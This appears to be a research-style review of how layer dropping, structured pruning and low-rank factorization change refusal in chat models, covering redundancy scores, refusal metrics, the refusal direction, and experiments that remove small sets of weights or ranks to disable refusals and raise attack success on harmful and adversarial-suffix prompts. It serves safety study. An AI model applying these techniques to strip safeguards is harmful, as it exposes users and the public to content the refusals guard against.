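# Refusal behavior after layer dropping, structured pruning and low-rank factorization of language models

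## How layers, heads, channels and ranks are removed, and how refusal is measured

Large language models are expensive to run, so engineers compress them, making them smaller or faster while trying to preserve their abilities. Quantization stores each weight (a number the network learned in training) with fewer bits. Distillation trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one. Structured pruning removes whole layers, attention heads or channels. Low-rank factorization replaces a large weight matrix with the product of two thinner ones.

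Structured pruning and low-rank factorization both discard parts of a trained network, so they need a rule for deciding which parts matter least. Researchers usually test the compressed model on knowledge and reasoning questions. Chat models have also learned to refuse harmful requests, and a rule that preserves test scores may not preserve this behavior.

### The transformer and its residual stream

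Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, typically a list of a few thousand numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers (32 in Llama-3-8B), each with an attention part followed by an MLP (multilayer perceptron, or feed-forward network). The attention part has several heads that run in parallel, and each head adds information from earlier tokens to a token's vector. The MLP processes each token's vector separately, expanding it into a wider set of internal activations and projecting the result back to the original size. A channel is one coordinate of a layer's internal activations, together with the weights that produce or use it.

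Neither part overwrites the token's vector. Each adds its output to a running total, the residual stream. Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, use this structure to explain why a model still runs with a layer missing. If x is the vector entering a layer and f(x) is what the layer computes from it, the vector leaving is

x + f(x).

Each layer adds its output f(x) to its input x, so the final vector is the starting vector plus one contribution per layer. Deleting a layer removes one term from the sum, and the next layer receives x instead of x + f(x). Both have the same shape, so the model can still run.

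The layers' contributions are not independent, because deleting one layer alters the vector from which every later layer computes its own. Gromov and colleagues therefore expect deletion to be safe only where a layer's contribution f(x) is small compared with its input x. They also expect early deletions to do more harm than late ones, since the error affects more layers.

### Choosing layers

A redundancy score ranks components by how little their removal should change the model on some chosen text. For layers, Men, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *ShortGPT*, proposed Block Influence (BI), which remains in use. Let a be a token's vector as it enters a layer and b the same token's vector as it leaves. Then

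BI = 1 − mean of (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖),

with the mean running over all tokens of the sample text. The fraction is the cosine similarity of the two vectors and equals 1 when they point the same way, so a layer that hardly turns the vector scores near 0. The method runs the text through the model, records the vectors, sorts the layers by score and deletes the lowest. On Llama-2-13B, deleting about a quarter of the parameters this way kept 91.6% of the average benchmark score.

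Gromov and colleagues score each block of n consecutive layers by the angle between the last token's vector before the block and its vector after. They use the last token because it is the only one that depends on the whole sequence. They remove the block with the smallest average angle and connect the layers on either side. They also tried a simpler rule, deleting the deepest layers except the final one, and it did nearly as well after some retraining. The final layer needs to be kept. When Men and colleagues deleted it from Llama-2-7B, perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose from 7.60 to 13.37, and most of the damage came from losing the layer's MLP.

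Cosine similarity ignores length, and length turns out to matter. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PRUNE&COMP*, observed that every layer enlarges the residual stream, in one early layer by more than 70%, so any deletion leaves later layers with vectors that are too small. Rescaling the remaining weights repairs part of the damage. Their paper is also a fair picture of current practice, since it compares five redundancy scores on the same models. Besides the two similarity scores, it includes the rise in perplexity when a layer is missing, a gradient-based estimate, and the plain size of the weights. (It writes BI without the "one minus", so there a high score marks a redundant layer.)

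In this comparison, which score worked better depended on how performance was measured, even without considering refusal. With five of LLaMA-3-8B's 32 layers removed, the perplexity-based score gave the best average perplexity, 15.5 against 27.6 for the block-similarity score. On nine question-answering tests, however, the block-similarity score kept 90.9% of the original performance, while the perplexity-based score kept 77.8%.

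Elaborate layer-importance scores do not always outperform simpler methods. Lu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Reassessing Layer Pruning in LLMs*, got their best results by cutting the final layers and retraining the output head and the last three remaining layers. *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity* (2026) found that its own score did about as well as cosine similarity after retraining when a quarter of LLaMA-3-8B was removed, and better only when half was removed.

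The layer dropping described above is permanent, whereas layer skipping leaves the weights in place and bypasses layers at run time for some tokens. In *SafeDepth* (Li and Harris, 2026), a small router uses each token's vector to determine, at every layer, whether to run that layer. A skipped layer still computes the keys and values that later tokens need for attention, and a small adapter replaces the rest of the layer's computation.

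### Choosing heads and channels

Removing an attention head or a channel is more complicated than removing a layer because its weights are spread across several matrices. A head uses a slice of the query, key and value matrices and a matching slice of the output matrix. If only some of these slices are removed, the remaining matrices may have incompatible shapes or entries that no longer correspond. *LLM-Pruner* (Ma, Fang and Wang, 2023) automatically identifies the parts that must be removed together. It starts from any one neuron, finds every neuron that depends solely on it, repeats the search from those, and keeps or removes the resulting group as a unit.

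The score for a group comes from calculus. Let L be the model's next-token prediction loss on some sample text and w a weight. Setting w to zero changes the loss by approximately

|w · ∂L/∂w|,

the first term of a Taylor expansion. For a fully trained model this term would be close to zero on its own training data. Ma and colleagues point out that the sample text is not that data, so the gradient does not vanish and carries usable information. They add an approximate second-order term in some variants, combine the values within each group by sum, product or maximum, and cut the lowest-scoring groups. Removing 20% of LLaMA-7B took its average on seven multiple-choice tests from 63.3 to 56.8, and brief retraining brought it back to 60.1.

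Computing gradients for every weight takes a lot of memory, so later methods, which *TriSP* (2026) surveys, estimate the same quantity from small adapter matrices. Other scores need no gradients. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) identifies heads that put most of their attention on the start-of-text token, which carries little information, and finds that removing them barely changes accuracy.

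### Choosing ranks

Singular value decomposition (SVD) writes a weight matrix as a sum of rank-one matrices, each defined by an input direction, an output direction and a strength, called the singular value. Truncated SVD keeps only the k matrices with the largest singular values, so their sum has rank k. If the original matrix has m rows and n columns, the truncated version can be stored as two thin matrices with k(m + n) numbers in total, instead of mn.

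Low-rank factorization saves less storage than the cut in rank suggests. A 4096 by 4096 matrix has 16.8 million weights. At rank 1024 its two factors have 1024 × 8192 weights, or 8.4 million, so halving the storage means cutting the rank by three quarters. At rank 2048 the factors are as large as the original matrix, and above that they are larger. A 20% saving allows a rank of only about 1638, or 40% of the full 4096.

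Plain truncation does badly in language models because it treats all inputs as equally likely. A pattern can be weak in W and still matter if the model's activations often point along it. *ASVD* (2023) rescales the matrix by typical activation sizes before decomposing it. *SVD-LLM* (2024) uses a step called whitening, which builds a matrix S with SSᵀ = XXᵀ, where X holds the activations from sample text, and decomposes WS instead of W. The squared error in the layer's output then equals the sum of the squares of the dropped singular values, so dropping the smallest ones gives the lowest error possible at that rank on that text.

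*Zero Sum SVD* (Abbasi, Thrash and colleagues, 2026) adds a gradient estimate of how dropping each pattern changes the model's loss, and lets different matrices end up with different ranks. In its comparison on Vicuna-7B, a chat model, the methods that use information about the inputs did much better than plain SVD. At 20% compression, perplexity on WikiText-2 (a set of Wikipedia articles) rose from 6.8 to more than 18,000 with plain SVD, but only to 16.2 with *ASVD*, 8.4 with *SVD-LLM* and 8.1 with *Zero Sum SVD*.

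A "50%" model in one low-rank paper may differ greatly from a "50%" model in another, because compression percentages are not always calculated the same way. Abbasi and colleagues mostly count stored parameters. *Decomposed Trust* (Asante, Chowdhury and Li, 2025) divides the sum of the retained singular values by the sum of all singular values.

### The text behind the scores, and the training afterwards

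All of these scores except raw weight size depend on calibration data, the text researchers run through the model to compute them. This text is usually short and general.

| Work | What it removes | Calibration text |
|---|---|---|
| Men and colleagues | Layers | PG19, a collection of books |
| Gromov and colleagues | Blocks of layers | C4, cleaned web text |
| Chen and colleagues | Layers | WikiText-2, 128 sequences of 2048 tokens |
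| Ma and colleagues | Heads and channels | BookCorpus, 10 samples of 128 tokens |
| Abbasi and colleagues | Ranks | WikiText-2, 256 sequences of 2048 tokens |

Ma and colleagues' sample contains only 1,280 tokens. None of these sets is a collection of harmful requests, and any chat model refusals in them would be there only by accident. *Pruning Weights but Not Truth* (2025) describes C4 as the default for pruning methods.

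The choice of calibration text can strongly affect which abilities survive pruning, even when scores on common-sense tests change little. *LaCo* (2024), which merges layers, swapped Wikipedia for BookCorpus and saw almost no change on three benchmarks, but both sources are ordinary prose and all three benchmarks test common sense or reading. Xu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Calibration for High-Sparsity LLM Pruning*, tested a wider range of abilities after removing 60% of the individual weights of LLaMA-3.1-8B. This is unstructured pruning, which is related to the methods above but not one of them. With C4 as calibration text, the model kept 61% of its general ability and 0.4% of its coding ability. With a mixture that included code and mathematics, it kept 52% of its coding ability. The average on two common-sense tests differed by less than three points across the calibration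 sets they compared.

Low-rank methods show a milder version of the same bias. When Abbasi and colleagues tested *SVD-LLM* on LLaMA-7B, with calibration on WikiText-2, perplexity rose by 40% on WikiText-2 and roughly doubled on two other datasets.

Neither of these experiments measured refusal, but they give reason to worry that a component will score as redundant if it does little on books and web pages but acts strongly on a harmful request. Whether real models contain such components, and whether the scores mark them for removal, has to be tested. A few studies do calibrate on harmful prompts. *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) prunes with one calibration set meant to preserve safety and another meant to preserve usefulness. *What Breaks and What Comes Back* (Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues, 2026) computes Block Influence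 on 126 examples, 21 of which come from a pool that mixes harmful and harmless requests.

After the cut, many methods add recovery training, also known as healing, which is a short period of fine-tuning or distillation meant to restore lost performance. Most train only small add-on matrices (low-rank adapters, or LoRA) and leave most of the original weights unchanged. The training data varies. Gromov and colleagues use 164 or 328 million tokens of C4, while Ma and colleagues use about 50,000 examples from Alpaca, a set of instructions with answers. Dhoka and colleagues have the unpruned model write the target answers, including its answers to harmful prompts. A published "pruned model" may therefore have been both pruned and retrained, and the retraining alone can change refusal.

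### How models learn to refuse, and how researchers count refusals

A language model first learns to predict text from a very large collection. Developers then fine-tune it on instructions with good answers and, for most chat models, on examples or human preferences that favor declining harmful requests. The amount of this safety training varies widely between models. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) notes that Mistral-Instruct had instruction tuning but no explicit safety training, while Qwen models refuse some requests even before fine-tuning. Many pruning papers test base models, which have had no fine-tuning, so their experiments were unlikely to detect a loss of refusal. For example, Men and colleagues show layer redundancy on the base versions of Llama-2 and Baichuan2.

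For models that do refuse, the basic measure is the harmful compliance rate, which is the share of harmful requests that a model answers with harmful content, as scored by a stated judge. A lower rate is safer. Many papers report an attack success rate (ASR), which is sometimes the same measure and sometimes only the share of responses that lack a refusal phrase. *HarmBench* (2024), a standard set of harmful requests with its own trained classifier, lists the methods earlier work used to compute ASR, including substring matching, GPT-4 as a judge, a fine-tuned classifier and reading by hand. Because these methods differ, figures from different papers are often not comparable.

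Phrase matching requires the fewest resources. Dhoka and colleagues count a response as a refusal if one of 27 phrases occurs in its first 300 characters. This method agreed with one author's blind labels on 92% of 240 responses and slightly undercounted refusals. They also found that a bug had made the matcher miss every refusal written with a curly apostrophe, which Llama-3.2 uses. Phrase lists can also overcount refusals. The keyword count in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* includes answers that merely add a caution.

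A model can answer a harmful prompt in a harmless way, so *The Safety-Aware Denoiser for Text Diffusion Models* (2026) reports refusal separately from harmful content. Trained judges such as Llama Guard and WildGuard measure harm more directly by rating the content of the response. However, *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that automated judges did only slightly better than chance, on average, at scoring responses to adversarial prompts, partly because such prompts produce distorted text unlike anything in the judges' training data.

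Compression can also distort text when no attacker is involved. A matcher counts degenerate output (looping or incoherent text) as compliance because it contains no refusal phrase. A judge may label it harmful because it stays on topic, or safe because it has no meaningful content. Azizi, Potraghloo and colleagues (2026) handle this better than most in *Running Fewer Loops Removes Refusal Behaviour in Recurrent-Depth Language Models*. They study models that apply one block of layers repeatedly. Before scoring safety, they discard any response in which more than a quarter of the three-word sequences are repeats, or more than 2% of neighboring words are duplicates, and they report how many responses remain.

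A model that refused everything would get a perfect safety score, so a careful study also measures false refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. *XSTest* (2023) supplies safe questions that superficially resemble unsafe ones, such as how to blow up a balloon. The false refusal rate depends heavily on the test set. Li and Harris found that the unmodified Llama-3-8B-Instruct refused 4.4% of the safe prompts in *XSTest* but 21.9% of the harmless prompts in WildJailbreak.

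Azizi and colleagues measure a refusal gap, the refusal rate on harmful prompts minus the rate on harmless ones. This helps because a high refusal rate on harmful prompts can be misleading by itself. Their comparison model, an ordinary Qwen3-1.7B stopped after a quarter of its depth, solved none of the mathematics problems they set, yet it scored as refusing 95% of harmful prompts. It scored as refusing 99% of harmless ones too, so its gap was about zero.

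Combined scores can also hide large changes in refusal. Dhoka and colleagues average the refusal rate on unsafe prompts with the answer rate on safe ones. The original Qwen2.5-1.5B refused 97% of unsafe prompts and 51% of safe ones, for a score of 0.73. One pruned and retrained version refused 50% and 6%, for a score of 0.72. The score barely changed even though the second model answered half of the unsafe prompts, so both rates have to be reported.

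### The refusal direction

Some studies measure refusal in the model's activations instead of its responses. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), by Arditi and colleagues, computes the difference between the average residual-stream activations on harmful and harmless instructions, a vector called the refusal direction. Suppressing this direction sharply reduced refusals of harmful requests, and adding it made chat models refuse harmless ones. Compression researchers can also use the direction to test whether the internal signal is still present after compression and whether the remaining layers still respond to it.

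Later work suggests that refusal involves more than one direction. *Minionese* (2026) summarizes findings that families of directions can each control refusal and that models represent the harmfulness of a request separately from the decision to refuse it. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed directions for 11 kinds of refusal and found that they were distinct, though the safety-related ones were closer to each other than to others, such as refusals over missing abilities. A study that tracks a single direction through pruning may therefore capture only part of the behavior.

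### What "accuracy" means in pruning papers

Claims about refusal and accuracy also depend on how accuracy is measured. Most pruning papers report perplexity and multiple-choice tests such as MMLU (school and professional exam questions), ARC, PIQA and HellaSwag. Abbasi and colleagues report seven tests of this general kind. To score these tests, software typically picks the listed option to which the model assigns the highest probability. This method doesn't require the model to write anything, whereas a refusal is text that the model has to produce.

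Pruning can harm text generation much more than multiple-choice accuracy. When Men and colleagues pruned 27% of Llama-2-7B, its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, fell only from 45.4 to 44.0, while its score on XSum, a summarization task, fell from 19.4 to 0.7. Gromov and colleagues likewise found that MMLU stayed flat until they had removed a large fraction of the layers, but any pruning hurt performance on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. The multiple-choice format may also interfere with refusal, as *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) reports for WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge.

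Raw scores can hide how much a pruned model has lost, because some of the score requires no ability. Random guessing scores about 25% on a four-option test such as MMLU, and a model that never refuses scores 0.5 on Dhoka and colleagues' combined safety measure. With these baselines subtracted, their Llama-3.2-1B kept none of its measured knowledge and 39% of its safety after pruning. Without the subtraction, it kept 76% of its MMLU score and 75% of its safety score, so the two seem to decline about equally.

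A loss of refusal is disproportionate if refusal falls more than capability does on a comparison stated in advance. If capability is measured only with MMLU, almost any task that requires writing will seem to collapse first. It is fairer to compare refusal with other tasks that require the model to write its answer. Azizi and colleagues do this by running GSM8K under the same decoding settings as their safety prompts.

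## The view that compression removes refusal first

One view predicts that compression will damage refusal more than other abilities. Refusal training comes late and uses far less text than the training before it. If it changes only a few weights, and those weights have little effect on ordinary calibration text, a redundancy score will mark them as redundant and the compressor will remove them. Benchmark scores would barely change, so the loss would go unnoticed until a user made a harmful request that the original model would have declined.

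*Securing LLMs in the Wild* (2026), a survey of security problems in locally run models, gives perhaps the strongest version of this argument. It claims that safety training is such a small part of the whole that a pruning algorithm treats the pathways behind it as noise, removing these small, specialized weights while leaving the ability to write coherent text fully intact. The survey asserts this mechanism without measuring it.

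Some evidence suggests that refusal is a fairly shallow addition to a model. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* isolates the part of alignment training that only changes how a model picks its next word. This part accounted for much of the training's effect, especially on safety and detoxification, though tasks that needed reasoning or context relied on deeper changes. *Alignment-Weighted DPO* (2026) reports that refusals persisted after the attention heads most important for reasoning were switched off. That result supports the idea that refusal and capability use partly different components. But here capability failed before refusal did, so separability alone does not determine which of the two compression will damage.

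### Separating refusal from capability

Most of the case for this view rests on an experiment by Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*. They tried to find the smallest part of Llama-2-chat used only for refusal, in both the 7B and 13B versions. These models had public weights and extensive safety training.

They scored every weight on each of two sets of examples, using the weight-times-gradient estimate that some structured pruning methods also use. The safety set paired harmful instructions with refusals written by the 7B model. The utility set paired ordinary instructions with ordinary answers, with anything related to safety filtered out.

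A weight can score high on the safety set without being specific to refusals. A model has to process a request for help with fraud and write a grammatical sentence to decline it, and it uses the same weights for many other things. Wei and colleagues therefore took the weights that mattered most for refusals and excluded those that also ranked among the most important for ordinary answers. They call the remaining weights "neurons", but each is a single entry in a matrix, and they are scattered throughout the network.

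They did something similar with ranks. For each weight matrix, they found the output directions that matter most when the model refuses and those that matter most when it answers ordinary instructions. They then removed only the part of the refusal directions at right angles to the ordinary-instruction directions.

They tested the damaged models on 100 harmful prompts that they had not used in the scoring, and counted any response without a refusal phrase as a successful attack. They measured capability as the average accuracy on six multiple-choice tests. The ranges below cover the best results they list for the 7B model.

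| Removed from Llama-2-7B-chat | ASR, ordinary prompts | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0.58 |
| Separated weights, under 1% of the total | 0.06 to 0.21 | 0.54 to 0.58 |
| Separated weights, 2% to 3% of the total | 0.70 to 0.92 | 0.51 to 0.53 |
| Separated ranks, under 2.5% of the total | 0.65 to 0.71 | 0.57 to 0.59 |

The paper's best-known figures, 3% of weights and 2.5% of ranks, come from these results. The rank result is more convincing. In one case the attack success rate reached 0.71 while accuracy stayed at 0.58, the same as in the original model.

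The loss of capability in the weight result is larger than it seems. Three of the six tests offer two options and three offer four, so guessing would score about 0.375 on average. The fall from 0.58 to 0.51 therefore removes about a third of the model's advantage over guessing. Multiple-choice tests and phrase counts could also miss damage to the model's writing.

On the 13B model, the ranking of the two methods reversed. Removing about 1.5% of the weights raised ASR to 0.86, with accuracy at 0.55. When ranks were removed instead, ASR was only 0.30 to 0.41 where accuracy stayed at 0.60 or above, and ASR reached 0.91 only where accuracy fell to 0.52.

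The damage from smaller cuts showed mainly on prompts with adversarial suffixes, which are strings of text added to make a model comply. The original 13B model complied with none of these prompts in the test, but after losing less than 1% of its weights, it complied with 82% to 92% of them. On ordinary harmful prompts, its attack success rate (ASR) was 0.13 to 0.30, and its accuracy was 0.60. A compressed model could therefore pass a plain refusal test despite having lost much of its resistance to attack.

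### What the same experiments say against the view

When Wei and colleagues skipped the separation step and removed the weights that scored highest on refusals, the 7B model lost its refusals completely. Its accuracy also fell to about 0.35, no better than guessing. Removing only the most important rank for safety, out of 4,096, lowered accuracy to 0.38. So the weights that matter most for refusal are largely weights that the model needs for other tasks too. Wei and colleagues suggest that refusals fail in such a model because it can no longer write grammatical text.

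Random removal hurt both as well. Accuracy dropped below 0.5 once about 10% of the weights had gone, and safety declined noticeably.

They also did the opposite, removing the weights that mattered least on the safety set. On the 7B model, the attack success rate under ordinary prompts stayed close to zero until more than half of the weights were gone. The model also became slightly harder to attack by changing how it samples words. On the 13B model, pruning with one of the two importance scores they tried brought the same improvement, but pruning with the other made the model easier to attack. Removing the ranks least relevant to safety also brought a slight improvement on both models. The results for adversarial suffixes were erratic, possibly because the suffixes had been designed for the unmodified model.

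A model can lose half its weights and still refuse if the calibration data consists of refusals, which is good evidence that refusal is not inherently fragile under pruning. This finding also supports one part of the view, that the choice of calibration data matters a great deal.

A later paper, *Pruning Unsafe Tickets* (2026), turned the idea into a safety method by searching step by step for weights that contribute to unsafe answers. The method cut the rate of unsafe responses to 4.33% on Mistral-Nemo and 3.83% on Mistral-Small while largely preserving usefulness. A cruder version that removed 3% of the weights in one pass lowered the utility score from 8.07 to 2.70 for a modest gain in safety.

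Refusal is easier to separate from utility in some parts of the network than in others. Wei and colleagues measured the overlap between the top-scoring weights for safety and for utility in each matrix, dividing the number of weights in both groups by the number in at least one. The overlap was lower in MLP matrices than in attention matrices, and a comparison of ranks gave the same pattern. Whole attention heads, chosen by how well their outputs distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, isolated refusal less well than single weights did. If the pattern holds elsewhere, cutting the MLP is more likely to damage refusal alone than cutting attention is.

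### Repetitions on the same model and on newer ones

Karamat and Chamon (2026), in *How Fragile Is On-Device Language Model Safety?*, repeated the experiment on Llama-2-7B-chat with different capability tests. Removing less than 0.2% of the weights, all in the MLP, produced an ASR of 53% and lowered accuracy from 52.2% to 51.6%. Removing about 3% of the weights, from all parts of the layers, produced an ASR of 91% but lowered accuracy to 47.1%. The concentration in the MLP is consistent with the earlier overlap result. However, they used the same model, source of harmful prompts and kind of phrase matching as the original study, and did not compare the results with random removal.

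The location of refusal appears less definite in newer models. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* removed refusal from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with the method of Wei and colleagues and, separately, with its own method, which removed about 2,600 times fewer weights. The two resulting models behaved similarly, though removing more weights harmed general abilities somewhat more. The two sets of removed weights overlapped by only 0.02%, so the often-cited 3% of weights is not the only set whose removal stops refusal.

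Fine-tuning on harmless instructions can weaken refusal. Wei and colleagues tried to prevent this by freezing the weights most important for safety. Even with two thirds of all weights frozen, fine-tuning still raised the attack success rate (ASR) to 0.89, compared with 0.94 when nothing was frozen. They think fine-tuning creates new routes around the original safety mechanism. Ponkshe and colleagues (2026) looked for cleanly separable safety subspaces in model weights and found none, which is another reason for caution.

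The main experiment in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* also counts against this view. In Llama-3.1 and Qwen2.5, it identified a set of weights, about 0.001% of the total or less, that help the model write harmful answers. With these weights removed, the models produced much less harmful content, even under attack, and kept most of their general abilities. They also refused more often, sometimes when they had no reason to. Removing random sets of weights of the same size did not have the same effect. If harmful compliance, like refusal, depends on a few separable weights, then the small number of refusal weights is no reason to expect careless compression to make a model less safe, since it could just as well remove the weights behind harmful compliance.

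Safety does seem to be organized differently from some other abilities, since the same method could not isolate factual knowledge. The separation between harmful and ordinary answers was also clearer in models with alignment training than in their base versions, and it grew over successive training stages of OLMo-3-7B, an open model with published checkpoints. Mistral-7B-Instruct, which lacks such training, showed no such separation after its refusals were removed. So the view should fit heavily safety-trained models, such as Llama-2-chat, better than lightly trained ones.

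### From a targeted search to an ordinary compressor

Wei and colleagues searched for weights whose removal would damage refusal but spare accuracy. An ordinary compression method does not search for these weights, so the view holds only if redundancy scores computed on general data rank them low enough for the method to remove them.

The targeted experiments do not establish that compression removes refusal first. The step that separates safety-critical weights from generally useful ones excludes only the weights at the very top of the utility ranking. A weight just below the top can count as safety-critical and still be far more useful than most of the network, so a compressor that removes the bottom half of the ranking would keep it.

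The argument from sparse weights applies most directly to unstructured pruning, because the separated weights are scattered entries in the weight matrices. Layer dropping removes whole layers, each with about 200 million weights in a model the size of Llama-2-7B. Some of those weights may serve refusal, but layer dropping cannot remove them without removing the rest of the layer. The rank result is closer to low-rank factorization, although ordinary factorization does not select directions by their effect on refusal.

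Wanda and SparseGPT, two common unstructured methods, illustrate how ordinary scores behave. Wanda multiplies the size of a weight by the typical size of the activations that reach it. SparseGPT estimates how much each deletion will change a layer's output, then adjusts the surviving weights to compensate. In the models that *All-in-One* (2026) examined, a simple ranking by size would also have removed more than 90% of the weights that either method removed. For these methods, the premise therefore depends largely on whether refusal weights are small. *Securing LLMs in the Wild* says that they are, but gives no data.

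Li, Yi and colleagues (2025) test the premise most directly in *Hierarchical Safety Realignment*. They reason that regions that matter for safety contribute little to utility, so a method that ranks by utility is prone to remove them. They used Wanda to delete half the weights in the language part of six vision-language models, which take images as well as text. Wanda scored the weights using harmless images and instructions. A trained judge rated the models' responses to almost a thousand harmful prompts, and two tests of image and document understanding measured utility.

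| Model | Rise in ASR (points) | Fall in utility (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 12.6 | 2.2 |
| Qwen2-VL | 15.5 | 9.8 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision | 6.3 | 9.1 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Llama3 | 4.9 | 5.3 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral | 2.9 | 5.0 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Vicuna | 2.8 | 6.1 |

All six models became less safe. Qwen2.5-VL fits the view, since its ASR rose from 1.9% to 14.5% while its utility barely changed. But in the last four models, utility fell by more points than safety did. The two scales are not strictly comparable, and with this number of prompts, a change of three points could be partly due to chance. Still, the table does not show that compression generally removes refusal first.

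Whether safety or utility declined more also depended on the amount of pruning. When Li and colleagues removed 40% of the weights from Qwen2-VL, attack success rate (ASR) rose by 3.9 points and utility fell by 3.1. At 50%, safety had clearly declined more than utility. At 60%, ASR was 20.3 points above the original, but utility had fallen by 37.8 points. A study that tested only one of these levels could have supported either side, depending on which one it chose.

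Li and colleagues then looked for refusal weights among those Wanda had deleted. On Qwen2.5-VL, restoring about two in every million of the deleted weights recovered 27% of the lost safety. This is the best evidence for the missing premise, because it shows that pruning by an ordinary score removed a few weights that refusal depended on. These weights seem to have affected more than refusal, however, since in Qwen2-VL with 60% of its weights removed, the same kind of repair lowered ASR by only 1.4 points and raised utility by 15.2.

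The pruning method mattered as much as the model. With half its weights pruned, Qwen2.5-VL had an attack success rate of 14.5% under Wanda, 6.4% under a gradient-based score and 3.1% under SparseGPT. Utility stayed between 87% and 89% in all three cases.

This ordering seems to count against the idea that refusal disappears because the calibration data lacks refusals. SparseGPT relies on that data more heavily than Wanda does. Xu and colleagues found that changing the calibration text moved the general ability of a pruned LLaMA-3.1-8B by up to 18.8 points under SparseGPT but only 4.4 under Wanda. If missing refusals were the main problem, SparseGPT should have done worst on Qwen2.5-VL, but it did best. SparseGPT also adjusts the surviving weights, which may have repaired some of the damage. The comparison covers only one model, so it cannot establish whether missing refusals are the main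 cause.

In *Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs*, Patel, Gervacio and colleagues (2025) cite the 3% figure as a reason for concern and test structured pruning by removing 30% of the channels in selected layers of three chat models. One model refused 38% of the test prompts when an ordinary score chose the channels to remove, 32% when they were chosen at random, and 57% when the channels most active on harmful prompts were protected. Random removal did worse than the ordinary score on all three models.

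Pruning by the ordinary score removed some channels that refusal needed, but it did not remove them selectively, or refusal would have fallen more than it did under random pruning. The setup may have helped preserve refusal, because the method chooses channels at run time using scores that depend partly on the current prompt. Patel and colleagues also do not report general capability at the same level of pruning. Random pruning probably reduced capability more as well, so it is unclear whether the ordinary score reduced refusal more than capability.

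Layer dropping can reduce refusal even when it isn't aimed at refusal, as Dhoka and colleagues found in every model family they pruned. But we would also expect refusal to fall if pruning made the whole model worse, so the fall alone doesn't show that compression removes refusal first.

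## The views that refusal falls with everything else, or survives

The general-damage view holds that pruning may reduce refusal by making a model worse at all kinds of writing, including refusals, so the decline can be unrelated to safety. The survival view holds that removing parts of a model can leave refusal intact or even strengthen it, because the ability to write harmful answers also depends on a small set of weights.

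### Damage that multiple-choice tests miss

Wei and colleagues suggested that some of their pruned models stopped refusing because they could no longer write grammatical text, which is a version of the general-damage view. But most of the evidence for this view comes from research on reasoning and question answering that did not measure refusal, so applying it to refusal is an inference.

Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains*, pruned Qwen3-8B and s1.1-7B, two models that reason at length before answering. They deleted the layers with the lowest Block Influence, deleted the deepest layers, or merged neighboring layers. As they deleted more layers from Qwen3-8B by Block Influence, its MMLU score declined only gradually. Its accuracy on AIME24, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems that take thousands of tokens to solve, collapsed after they removed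 one layer and was near zero after they removed a tenth of the layers. Wang and colleagues conclude that claims of "lossless" pruning are based on tests too insensitive to detect the damage.

Their more detailed tests gave slightly better results for pruning. With one layer removed, Qwen3-8B still improved when it could reason for longer. With two or three removed, its accuracy dropped sharply and longer reasoning barely helped.

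Many of the failures were loops. Wang and colleagues counted a response as looping if it repeated the same 30-token sequence at least ten times. The original Qwen3-8B looped in 10% of responses, compared with 40% after Block Influence removed one layer and 100% after it removed two. Fine-tuning brought looping down to 3% or less, but the model's reasoning remained well below the original's, so a pruned model can write without looping and still be badly damaged.

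Long reasoning is too hard a task to compare fairly with refusal. An early error in a competition problem can spoil thousands of later tokens, while the first few words of a response often determine whether it is a refusal. Short written answers are a better comparison. In *Demystifying When Pruning Works via Representation Hierarchies*, He, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested such answers from Mistral-7B-Instruct after removing either the attention part or the MLP part from eight of its layers.

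| Removed | Five multiple-choice tests, average | Short factual answers (NQ-Open) | Five written tasks, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 69.3 | 27.9 | 22.3 |
| Eight attention parts | 69.8 | 20.9 | 13.2 |
| Eight MLP parts | 64.3 | 2.0 | 0.8 |

With eight attention parts removed, the model did slightly better on multiple choice but lost a quarter of its score on short factual answers. If refusal also fell by a quarter, comparing it only with the multiple-choice scores would make the damage look specific to refusal.

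He and colleagues trace the difference to the last step of the computation. A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, z, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. At the standard setting, the ratio between the probabilities of tokens i and j is

exp(zᵢ − zⱼ),

so a change of 1 in the gap between two scores multiplies the ratio by about 2.7. He and colleagues found that pruning a layer usually changed the direction of the score vector very little but changed the probabilities a lot. A multiple-choice test compares a few options once. A model that writes has to choose from the whole vocabulary at every step, and each choice affects the next.

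This explanation fits best when the model samples tokens according to their probabilities. Many evaluations instead use greedy decoding, which always takes the highest-scoring token, and softmax never changes which token that is. If the output changes under greedy decoding, pruning must have changed the order of the scores.

In *The Benchmark Illusion*, Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured that order. They removed half the individual weights of Qwen3-8B with Wanda and asked it the same questions in several formats and nine languages. They then divided the fall in accuracy in each format by the largest fall possible in that format. The result was 0.21 when the model had to write the answer unaided, 0.10 when the prompt listed the answer among other candidates, and 0.05 for multiple-choice scoring.

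Wen and colleagues describe the pruned model's missing answers as demoted rather than erased. When the model could still pick the right option but no longer wrote it, the first token of the right answer had a median rank of 3.5. Greedy accuracy fell from 46.9% to 37.8%, but the chance that at least one of ten random samples contained the right answer barely changed, from 57.0% to 56.3%.

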